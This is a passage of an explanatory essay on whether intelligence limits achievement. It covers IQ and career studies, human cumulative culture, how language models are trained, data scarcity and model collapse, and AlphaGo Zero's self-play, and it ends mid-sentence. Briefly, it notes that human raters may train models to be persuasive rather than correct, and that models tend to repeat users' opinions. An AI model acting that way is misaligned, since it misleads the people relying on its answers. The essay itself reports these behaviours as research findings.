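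This explains why culture changed so much faster than genes, but not why this happened only in humans. Chimpanzees also learn for decades, and the drawer experiment shows that some of what they learn can pass to others. Something must have made transmission work far better in humans, and changes in the brain are the obvious candidate.

Yudkowsky makes a broader case for brains in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit neighbours. The same kind of brain could later design a nuclear plant, once people had added ways of thinking that required no new biology. On this view, better brains made culture possible. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can improve it in a great many subjects at once. If such changes exist, AI developers could come across one too, whatever evolution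 was selecting for.

The home-raised apes support the first part of this argument, because they had access to human culture but could make little use of it. It is less clear that the change was small, since it took millions of years and tripled the size of the brain. Crossing one threshold also does not show that another exists above the human level.

### Consequences for AI

If Yudkowsky is right, a developer might find a change that makes an AI much more general, then quickly increase its abilities by adding computing power. Skull size and food supply limit the human brain, but a company can run a working AI on a hundred times as many chips. Earlier systems might give little warning, just as chimpanzees' abilities give little hint that a related species could build a space programme. The limit claim would then be false, at least for work that depends mainly on thinking.

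If Vinding is right, the same improvement would add one more very capable contributor to a world economy that already has many. Growth might still speed up, but the speedup would come from many machines and people exchanging what they learn, as the dispersal claim predicts.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI to speed up its own development gradually until the whole field was moving twice as fast. Each later doubling would take less time, as in Solomonoff's calculation. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but people would see its earlier stages.

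Pope also thinks a fast rise in AI capability is possible, either because AI does AI research or because it gathers new training data far faster than people can. Neither process resembles what happened to our ancestors, who never redesigned their own brains. Language models can already absorb much more of human culture than the home-raised apes could. If the human leap came mainly from gaining that ability, AI cannot repeat the leap by becoming slightly better at absorbing culture. An intelligence explosion would then have to come from something new, such as a machine that improves its own design.

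## Whether exceptional intelligence brings exceptional achievement

Humans and chimpanzees differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much intelligence alone contributes to the gap. Comparing people with one another is easier. Two pupils can have the same classroom, teacher and books, and one may still learn far faster. If intelligence is the main limit on achievement, the most intelligent people should do things that nobody else can.

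Chollet argued in 2017 that they don't, and drew a conclusion about machines:

1. If brains were the main limit on problem-solving, people with extremely high IQs would solve great problems that defeat everyone else.
2. Tens of thousands of such people are alive, and hardly any of them do this.
3. So their surroundings must be holding them back.
4. A superhuman AI in the same surroundings would come up against the same limit.

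Chollet accepted that IQ matters over the ordinary range, and that someone with a score of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with 70. But he claimed that the link breaks down at higher scores, so that someone with 170 has no better chance of a great achievement than someone with 130. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes his examples of the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and reported one of 124. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with an IQ of 170 or more would solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

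### Scores too rare to measure

The figure of 50,000 depends on which IQ scale one uses. Test publishers set the average at 100 and choose a standard deviation, which fixes how widely the scores spread. Some older tests use a standard deviation of 16, so a score of 170 is 4.4 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 164,000 would score that high or higher, or 49,000 people in a world of eight billion. Most tests now use 15, and on that scale about one person in 650,000 would reach 170, or some 12,000 worldwide.

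The smaller number barely weakens Chollet's argument, since 12,000 geniuses should still be enough to have a noticeable effect. But both numbers come from a formula rather than a count. Publishers calibrate the test on a sample of perhaps a few thousand people. A sample that size will almost certainly contain nobody at the one-in-650,000 level, so any score of 170 is an extrapolation. The test also can't measure ability beyond its hardest questions, and near the top a single careless slip can lower a score by several points.

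Luck also tends to inflate very high scores. If 90 percent of the variation in scores on a test reflects lasting differences between people and the rest is chance, the best estimate of the true level of someone who scores 170 is 100 + 0.9 × 70, or 163. Many famous childhood IQs come from an older method that divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old got 167. That score shows the child was well ahead for six, but it is weak evidence of how rare the child's ability would be in an adult.

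The scientists' scores are no more reliable. Feynman was recalling a school test, and it is unclear how much mathematics it included. In 1939 he finished among the top five in a national mathematics contest for American undergraduates, which is hard to reconcile with a mathematical ability that one person in 25 would match. Feynman and Watson are also famous examples because their scores are surprising. Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe more systematically tested a group of eminent American scientists, including the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger. According to *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), such scientists were far outliers even among researchers.

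### Following gifted children

Researchers can also test children and then follow them to see what they achieve. The psychologist Lewis Terman began doing this in California in 1921. Teachers nominated their brightest pupils, Terman's assistants tested them, and about 1,500 children joined the study, most with an IQ of at least 135. None of them won a Nobel Prize. Two boys who scored too low to join later did: Alvarez, whom Roe later tested as an eminent scientist, and William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor.

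A group of 1,500 highly intelligent people would probably include no Nobel Prize winners in science, even if high intelligence were necessary to win. If one person in a million wins, and every winner comes from the most intelligent 1 percent, then one in 10,000 of that top 1 percent will win, and a group of 1,500 should contain an average of 0.15 winners. This story is therefore weak evidence that IQ doesn't matter much, though people often tell it to make that point. The two rejections do show that one childhood test is a poor way to pick out particular people.

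Terman's group did well by ordinary standards. By 1954 the 800 or so men in it had produced more than 1,400 professional articles and 150 patents, which Terman thought was at least ten times what 800 men picked at random would have. Some of that must be due to their families, who were better off than average, and to Terman, who wrote letters of recommendation for some of the men.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test meant for much older students. Its harder questions produced very different scores among children who would all have got nearly everything right on a school test. One analysis followed 2,409 participants from the top 1 percent for more than 25 years. According to *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the highest-scoring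 group, who scored at the one-in-10,000 level, were much more likely than the lowest-scoring group to earn doctorates, publish, win tenure at a research university or hold a patent.

On the usual scale, the top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 135 and the top one in 10,000 at about 156. So differences in ability are still associated with differences in achievement well above the point where Chollet thought the link broke down. A separate programme at Duke University followed 259 people at the one-in-10,000 level. By age 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents. Most had not done anything world-changing, which is Chollet's point, but as a group they had achieved far more than is usual.

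These children and their parents knew that the children had scored well. A high score could lead to summer courses, advanced classes and confidence, which may explain part of their later success. These benefits explain differences within the group less well, since all the children knew they had scored well, though the highest scorers may have received more help.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, looked for a point at which more ability stops helping or starts to do harm. They found no such point in four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. The samples represented the general population rather than people selected for talent. Higher ability in youth went with better results in most areas of later education, work, health and social life, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A curve explained, on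 average, only 0.1 percent more of the differences between people than a straight line did.

Particular outcomes can be exceptions. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports that people of average ability had the most debt, and those at both extremes the least. This relationship is nonlinear, but it doesn't suggest that greater ability stops bringing benefits.

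Representative samples contain few people with extremely high IQs. If IQ is normally distributed, a sample of 48,558 people should include about 1,100 with an IQ above 130 and 65 above 145, but most likely nobody at 170. Brown and colleagues therefore have strong evidence against the popular idea that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120, but no evidence about the people Chollet had in mind.

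### The most highly paid men in Sweden

The best evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all men used to take a military test at 18 or 19. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later pay. They averaged each man's earnings over 11 years centred on age 40, according to an extract from their methods on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

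This shows the ability of people who earn a lot, so it can't be used to work out how much able people earn. Suppose a country has 10,000 people of exceptional ability, of whom 2 percent reach the top of the pay scale, and a million people of good ability, of whom 0.2 percent do. The exceptional people are ten times as likely to reach the top, but only 200 of them do, compared with 2,000 of the others. People of good ability therefore make up ten out of every eleven people at the top.

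Luck makes this effect stronger. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu's model, in which each success makes the next one more likely. Early luck can then put a moderately skilled person ahead of a highly skilled one. Because moderately skilled people are much more common, the most successful people in the model are, on average, less skilled than slightly less successful people. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also pointed to luck and family background when it announced the Swedish result.

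The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö looked for it in data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and found the opposite. According to the summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, who score one standard deviation above middle earners. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any low-scoring men were among the top earners.

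The Swedish and Finnish curves relating ability to earnings look almost the same below the best-paid tenth but differ within it. Terviö (2023) could not explain the difference in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an earlier note on the Finnish figures. Swedish business owners may take more of their income as capital gains, which would not count as earnings, or the Swedes who later became rich may not have tried very hard on an army test.

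Neither result is strong evidence about extreme intelligence. Both armies graded recruits from 1 to 9, and in principle the top grade begins at an IQ of about 126, so it includes both Feynman's reported score and an IQ of 170. Pay is also a poor measure of solving great problems. Invention is a better one, and Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest score on a puzzle test were inventors, compared with under 1 percent of those below the median.

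### Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries

None of these studies compares people of equal ability in different surroundings, as a test of Chollet's argument should. The International Mathematical Olympiad makes such a comparison possible. Every year teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems, scored out of 42 points in total, and then go home to very different universities and job markets.

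Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and period, each extra point scored was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easy ones.

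The differences were largest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists who went on to earn a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. There were only 145 of these medallists, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Still, the world's best young mathematicians differed greatly in what they later achieved, and a test they took in their teens partly predicted those differences.

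Surroundings also mattered. Compared with contestants from rich countries who had the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. They published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations. Dividing the publication and citation gaps by the difference associated with one Olympiad point shows that each gap was equivalent to scoring about 13 points lower, slightly more than the standard deviation of 11 points among contestants.

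Agarwal and Gaule are cautious about the cause. Contestants from poor countries may have trained harder to reach the same score, cared less about mathematics for its own sake, or taken better-paid work because their families needed the money. Poor universities are another likely reason. The comparison also leaves out everyone whose talent nobody noticed. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the gold medals, so the full effect of being born in a poor country is presumably much larger.

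This is good evidence for the dependence claim, but it fits the limit claim less well. Higher scorers did better in poor countries too, though from a lower starting point. If surroundings imposed a firm ceiling, contestants from the same country would end up at about the same level whatever their scores.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

If ability keeps on helping, Chollet's observation that so few extremely able people do anything extraordinary still needs explaining. Shockley, whom Terman turned away as a boy, had a possible answer. In a 1957 paper, he counted the publications and patents of researchers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere, and found that a few produced many times more than their colleagues. He later became notorious for promoting eugenics, and the paper already contains hints of those views, but its arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

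The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* sets out the model. To publish a paper, a scientist has to

1. think of a good problem,
2. be able to work on it,
3. recognise a worthwhile result,
4. decide when to stop and write it up,
5. write adequately,
6. make use of criticism,
7. find the determination to submit the paper, and
8. persist in making the changes the journal asks for.

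If *p*₁ is the chance of getting past the first of these hurdles, *p*₂ the chance of getting past the second, and so on, then the scientist's output is proportional to

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

Small advantages build up into a large one because the chances multiply. The table compares imaginary scientists with a colleague who is average at everything.

| Scientist | Output compared with average |
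|---|---|
| 10 percent better at all eight steps | 2.1 times |
| 50 percent better at all eight | 25.6 times |
| 50 percent better at seven, but a tenth of the average at one | 1.7 times |
| Ten times better at one, but half the average at the other seven | 0.08 times |

A scientist can have brilliant ideas and publish almost nothing, because a single weak step limits how much they publish. Someone who always clears all the other hurdles but submits only one finished paper in twenty will publish at most one in twenty of their ideas. Greater intelligence won't help unless it makes them more willing to submit papers.

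In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, the physicist Clarence Zener (1968) tested how many factors are needed to fit the data. He assumed that each factor is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so that the average person has half the maximum. With *n* independent factors, the average output is then 1/2ⁿ of the highest possible. At Los Alamos, 161 researchers had published 258 papers in four years, or 1.6 each, and more than a third had published nothing. Three factors fitted these data well, with a highest possible output of eight times the average, or about 13 papers. With eight such factors, the highest possible output would be 256 times the average, or about 400 papers, and no researcher came near that number.

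So Shockley's list of eight is best taken as an illustration. The data do not identify the factors either, and Zener guessed his candidates (curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour) from years of teaching. Luck would also produce a few very productive people if early success made later success more likely, as in Denrell and Liu's model. Readers of the blog post raised that objection, and another reader pointed out that a scientist who is weak at one step can find a collaborator who is good at it.

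Even so, a simple answer to Chollet is that very high intelligence could be essential to great discoveries and still rarely lead to them. Suppose a great discovery requires an IQ of 170, unusual persistence, the right training, a well-chosen problem and the money to pursue it. If one person in ten meets each of the last four requirements, and the four are independent, then one in 10,000 meets them all. We should therefore expect about one of the 12,000 people with an IQ of 170 to meet the other four as well.

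The same arithmetic explains why intelligence alone achieves so little. This partly supports Chollet, because training and money are part of a person's surroundings, though persistence and knowing when to stop are not.

### From people to machines

Engineers could change several of these factors at once. Rejection doesn't make a program less productive, and training one copy well trains all the others. Shockley's limit also applies to the share of ideas that succeed, not to the number tried. Even if only one idea in twenty succeeds, a machine that tries a thousand times as many ideas as a person can produce a thousand times as much. It would lose that advantage if every idea needed a scarce laboratory or an expert's attention.

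Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published, objects to using human beings as the measure at all. It begins by repeating the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer, which was just the names von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples suggest that a few exceptionally able people have solved great problems, but nobody knows their IQs, and it would be circular to infer their intelligence from their discoveries.

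Yudkowsky's main point is that human minds differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the size of other people's or ten thousand times as fast. It can't have contained a large piece of new machinery either, because of the way people inherit genes. If a mental ability needed ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour any of the genes for contributing to that ability. Complicated machinery therefore has to be common to nearly everyone, and people differ mainly in how well it works. This fits geneticists' finding that inherited differences in test scores come from thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects.

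If that is right, Chollet's evidence comes from too narrow a range of minds to support a general conclusion. The failure of even the smartest chimpanzee to build a rocket does not show that no human could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also argues that no person, however gifted, could have invented the strategy of the board game Go alone and gone on to beat the best professionals, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

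An observation supports a theory only when it would be less likely if the theory were false. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine a world in which a mind a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could do enormously more than any human. Von Neumann himself would have been exactly as impressive in that world as he was in ours, so we can't use his career to determine whether we live in such a world.

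This seems right but incomplete, and IQ scores add to the difficulty. An IQ is a person's rank among other people, converted into points. A score of 170 doesn't mean 30 percent more intelligence than 130, any more than first place in a race means twice the speed of second. A mind more intelligent than every human has no place on the scale, so nobody can predict what it would achieve by extending the straight line that Brown and colleagues found.

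Their figures for how much ability matters don't measure the effect of a change in intelligence far larger than the differences among humans, either. Intelligence accounted for between 0.2 and 26 percent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. But a factor can explain few of the differences simply because people hardly differ in it. For example, oxygen explains almost none of the variation in exam marks because all exam rooms have about the same amount, even though every candidate needs it.

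If the human record can't show that a vastly greater mind would achieve little, as Chollet argues, it also can't show that such a mind would achieve a great deal, as Yudkowsky argues. Yudkowsky has to rely instead on comparisons with chimpanzees or Go, both of which have problems of their own.

The human studies are more useful for showing what a very able mind still needs. The gap between Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries is probably due in part to differences in money, equipment and teaching. A machine may need less teaching, but a shortage of computing power or laboratory time would limit it just as much. We would learn more from comparing AI systems directly than from any study of gifted people. Researchers could give a weaker and a stronger system the same tools, budget and time, and measure how much more the stronger one gets done.

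## AI that learns from the human record

A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, learns from a large share of everything available online, far more than even a very gifted person could read. The first main reply to the limit claim is therefore that, if human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, engineers can put that knowledge into the machine, and the lack of it will no longer hold the machine back.

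### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers begin with *pretraining*. They split an enormous body of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If the correct token's probability is *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for 1 percent. The training program repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the average penalty.

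Truth and skill both help to reduce the penalty, though it doesn't measure either directly. A model that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't. Grammar helps too, and models trained this way write grammatically. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, take this as a sign that models may be able to learn many features of language from patterns in text alone.

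A freshly pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. The ratings add knowledge that people seldom write out in full, such as what makes a reply useful or rude. But people can only reward qualities they recognise. If they can't tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, they may train the model to be persuasive rather than correct.

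Human ratings are no longer the main part of this later training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes a shift towards artificial practice tasks and carefully selected data. These later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. A current model starts as a predictor of human text, but much of its training now has other aims.

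### What people have not written down

The written record holds facts, arguments, stories, software and many prejudices, but it is poorer in skills that people teach by showing. Shalizi (2025) points out that culture always passes between minds in some outward form, such as speech, diagrams or body movements. The Yandruwandha used no writing to teach one another how to make nardoo safe to eat. Video records some of what a skilled person does, but not how hard a potter presses on the clay.

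Even language involves more than text. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) contrast models with children, who learn to talk by interacting with people they can see and hear, in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*. Models make up for the lack of interaction with far more text than any child encounters. This evidently works for producing language, but it tells us less about how people learn it.

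Pretraining can teach a model about institutions from the many documents they leave behind, but much of the context needed to do their work remains outside the model. A model may be able to recite a hospital's rules without being able to admit a patient or order a scan. Engineers can connect it to a hospital that does these things, but it will then depend on that hospital's staff and equipment.

### The comparison with print and markets

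Some researchers think it is a mistake to see language models as independent minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in Science, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, so a builder can respond to a copper shortage without knowing its cause.

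A language model condenses text in a similar way and, like a price, loses detail. It can also change the form of what it has absorbed, turning a dense argument into plain prose or a plain one into verse. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter-writers and the people who rated the model's answers, though the chatbot's conversational manner makes this hard to see.

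Farrell and colleagues contrast such technologies with intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and form new goals. Culture needs agents like these because imitation is useful only if somebody has found something worth imitating. They argue that making language models larger will not turn them into agents, although they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not become one.

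If they are right, the limit claim is plausible for language models, since rereading the books in a library doesn't improve the library. Farrell and Shalizi add a statistical argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may also give no sign when a case is unlike those in its training. New scientific problems are often such cases.

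The human record explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is a weaker guide to what the model can do. People also learn nearly everything they know from others, and some of them still make discoveries. Developers now run language models as agents that write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The error message gives the model information about that program that was not in its training data.

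AI has also gone beyond the record in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Training text cannot have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them.

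Farrell and colleagues stress that the comparison with print and markets does not imply slow or small change. James Evans, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2026 essay that predicts an intelligence explosion among people and AI agents together.

### Children, adults and models on the same tests

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models can innovate as well as imitate. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a choice of a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The teapot works because one can trace round it, but people associate the ruler with a compass. In a separate imitation task, participants had to choose the object that went best with the compass, so the ruler was correct.

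| Participants | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33 percent expected from random guessing on the innovation task, so familiar associations were leading it to wrong answers. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation. But GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors, and the gap between it and the children was smaller than the gap between the children and the adults. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado raised this objection in *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), then wrote 20 new problems that no model could have seen.

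On these problems, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points below people when it had to name an object at once. When it first assessed each object in turn, it scored 85 percent, within a point of the human average. One problem was to carry water without a glass, and the options were a swimming cap, a plate, a fork and an irrelevant object. GPT-3.5 chose the cap only 10 percent of the time. Some of its answers included the fact that a cap keeps water out, but it failed to apply this to keeping water in. GPT-4o chose the cap every time.

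Both models did badly when asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They usually picked a vegetable peeler, while 80 percent of people picked a ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. People still led by eight points when the number of choices rose from four to nine.

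Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) found larger weaknesses with a harder test, *CreativityBench*. They gave ten models 14,000 problems that required identifying a useful object, the part of it to use and the physical property that made it work. For example, the tip of a key can open a sealed box because it is rigid and sharp. Models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60 percent when they also had to get the part or property right. Increasing model size soon stopped improving performance. The researchers built the answer database with AI help, so the test may have marked some workable ideas as wrong. Even so, the results suggest that models' knowledge of everyday objects is patchy.

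Other research uses the *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. Children as young as four worked out its rule by experimenting. Yiu and colleagues described the children's trials to language models of the time, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to infer the rule. Because the machine and its name are invented, past culture should help little, although some models cited the laboratory's published papers.

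In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults and models chose their own trials to work out which of four objects were active and whether a machine started with any one active object on it or only with all of them together. The 16 possible sets of active objects and two rules gave 32 possible explanations. When the machine needed all the active objects, 34 of 51 adults identified both the rule and the objects. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 attempts, using about ten trials when it succeeded, compared with the adults' eleven. The other five models succeeded in 1 to 15 of 24 attempts.

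Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below the best people on this rule. But they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate. These people did need fewer trials, averaging 8.5.

Adults who only watched someone else's trials identified the right objects 45 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who experimented. This makes the earlier comparison between children and models look unfair, because the children had experimented and the models had only received reports. It may also point to a weakness of learning from the written record, which consists of trials that other people chose. However, Samiei and colleagues found that models did not consistently gain from choosing their own trials, so giving them control is not a complete remedy.

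Models may learn adults' habits along with their knowledge. GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that model agents tended to find the rule when one object was enough to produce an effect, but miss it when a combination was required. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), adults share this bias but young children do not. GPT-5's results suggest that the bias has largely disappeared in the strongest models.

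### Machine culture

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives machines a more active role than Farrell and colleagues do. It treats culture as an evolving system in which people produce different ideas, pass them on, and keep some while dropping others, with machines now taking part in all three processes. Its co-authors include Henrich, McElreath and Derex, who had earlier studied cumulative culture in people.

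Chatbots can preserve knowledge, much as books do, and answer a learner's questions like a teacher. In terms of Henrich's formula, they could reduce how much skill learners lose in copying. A good record of how to build a kayak might have spared the Polar Inuit forty years without kayaks. But models are less reliable for languages and communities that have left little text, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that using them to edit such people's writing could make it less distinctive.

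Machines add variety mainly by combining things. DALL·E, an early image generator, produced an armchair shaped like an avocado when asked for one. More usefully, one model can draw on research communities that rarely read each other's work or that publish in different languages. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) found AI agents on the social network Moltbook using an old method from Islamic scholarship, which traces a saying through the chain of people who passed it on. The agents used such chains to check whether software and stored memories were trustworthy.

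When people rate answers and choose between products, they influence which machine behaviour survives. This can favour the wrong behaviour. Brinkmann and colleagues note, for example, that models tend to repeat a user's stated opinions. People also get ideas from machines. Professional Go players' decisions improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Some of their new moves differed both from earlier human play and from AlphaGo's.

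A model that combines existing ideas can surpass any one of its sources. Suppose three people each answer a kind of question correctly 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority answer is then right 78 percent of the time. A model that learns the most common answer can therefore be more accurate than any of the three, although it will also repeat any mistake that most people share. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether a machine built on human concepts can produce anything valuable that lies entirely outside human culture.

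### A limited supply of text

Pretraining improves with more text, but people do not write fast enough to meet the demand. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Under a common rule of thumb, the amount of text should grow with the square root of computing, so it would have to double every year, or grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that suitable text could run out within the current decade.

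Models can write more text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found this degradation, known as *model collapse*, when they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones. A simple calculation shows one cause. If one sentence in a thousand concerns a rare subject, a model that copies this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences has a probability of

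(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of leaving the subject out altogether. A successor that learns only from those sentences can't recover it. Over many generations, rare subjects disappear and the output narrows, much as knowledge goes stale when people copy other copiers.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid the collapse if they keep the original data and add the new text to it. They worked out the effect in a simple statistical model, in which each generation fits a line to data containing random errors. If each generation's data replace the last, the expected error after *n* rounds is *n* times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, it is

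1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first error, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the error is therefore ten times as large in one case and only 1.55 times as large in the other. The tenth batch makes up just a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors have little influence.

Keeping old data prevents a decline but doesn't by itself take a model beyond what people know. For that, people or an automatic check must select the better outputs, and this selection supplies the new information. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in twenty attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If developers have a reliable way to recognise the successes, they can train the next model on them, and it will solve such problems more often.

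Genewein and colleagues suggest other sources of data, including simulations, agents' own experience, and conversations with millions or billions of users. They think data shortages could slow progress without stopping it. That seems reasonable for programming and mathematics, where mistakes are fairly easy to detect. Text will be harder to replace in subjects where nobody can quickly tell good answers from bad.

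### The abstraction barrier

Even unlimited text might not help if it all relied on the same concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the *abstraction barrier*. People formed concepts such as force and electric charge through long contact with the world, whereas language models learn the finished concepts from text. A model might therefore become extremely fast and well informed without being able to form a fundamentally new concept.

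They illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to the science known before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would arrive at general relativity. It would have no calculus, no law of gravitation and no theory of electromagnetism to build on.

They are probably right about that model, but no human scholar of the time could have done it either. Getting from Newton to relativity took more than two centuries, many mathematicians and physicists, and measurements nobody had yet made. The example supports the dependence claim but doesn't show that machines are worse than people at forming concepts. A fairer test would be to train a model on everything written before 1905, give it the experimental results Albert Einstein had, and see what it proposed.

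The recent mathematical proofs are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat or summarise what people have already found. They don't show whether the models can form new concepts, because a proof can be new and still use familiar ones.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways round the barrier. Even if each system stayed near the human level, developers could run very many fast copies and organise them into groups, which might achieve far more than one system. Alternatively, AI could learn new concepts from raw measurements by acting on the world and seeing what happens.

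The barrier would be harder to overcome if Alexander Lerchner, the DeepMind researcher who proposed it, is right. He argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If that means conscious experience, adding instruments might not be enough, and the argument rests on a disputed theory of mind. If computation lacks only contact with the world, engineers can supply it, as Chalmers said in answer to Heylighen.

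## AI that makes its own environments and tests

The second main reply to the limit claim is that a system can create its own practice and so go beyond the knowledge people give it. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. It learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, and within three days it was stronger than any human player, although people had been collecting knowledge of the game for thousands of years.

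AlphaGo Zero learned by *self-play*, in which a system trains on games or tasks against copies of itself. Self-play needs a *verifier*, an automatic check of whether the system's output is correct, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. If nothing determined who won, two copies of a bad player could play for years without improving.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built the program around one neural network, which started with random settings. For any board position, the network gives each possible move a probability, *p*, and a single value, *v*, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps.

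1. The network suggests moves, which are random at first.
2. A search improves on the suggestions. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time, it follows a line of play to a position it hasn't examined, uses the network to evaluate that position, and adds the result to the average for every move along the way.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. The result, *z*, is 1 for positions in which the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.
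4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its predictions closer to the actual results.

While looking ahead, the program follows whichever move has the highest total of

*Q* + *k* × *p* × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move),

where *Q* is the move's average evaluation so far and *k* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the tries add up, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions soon loses its appeal. The share of tries that each move ends up with, *π*, is usually a much better guide than the network's first guess.

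The training program then reduces a penalty, or loss:

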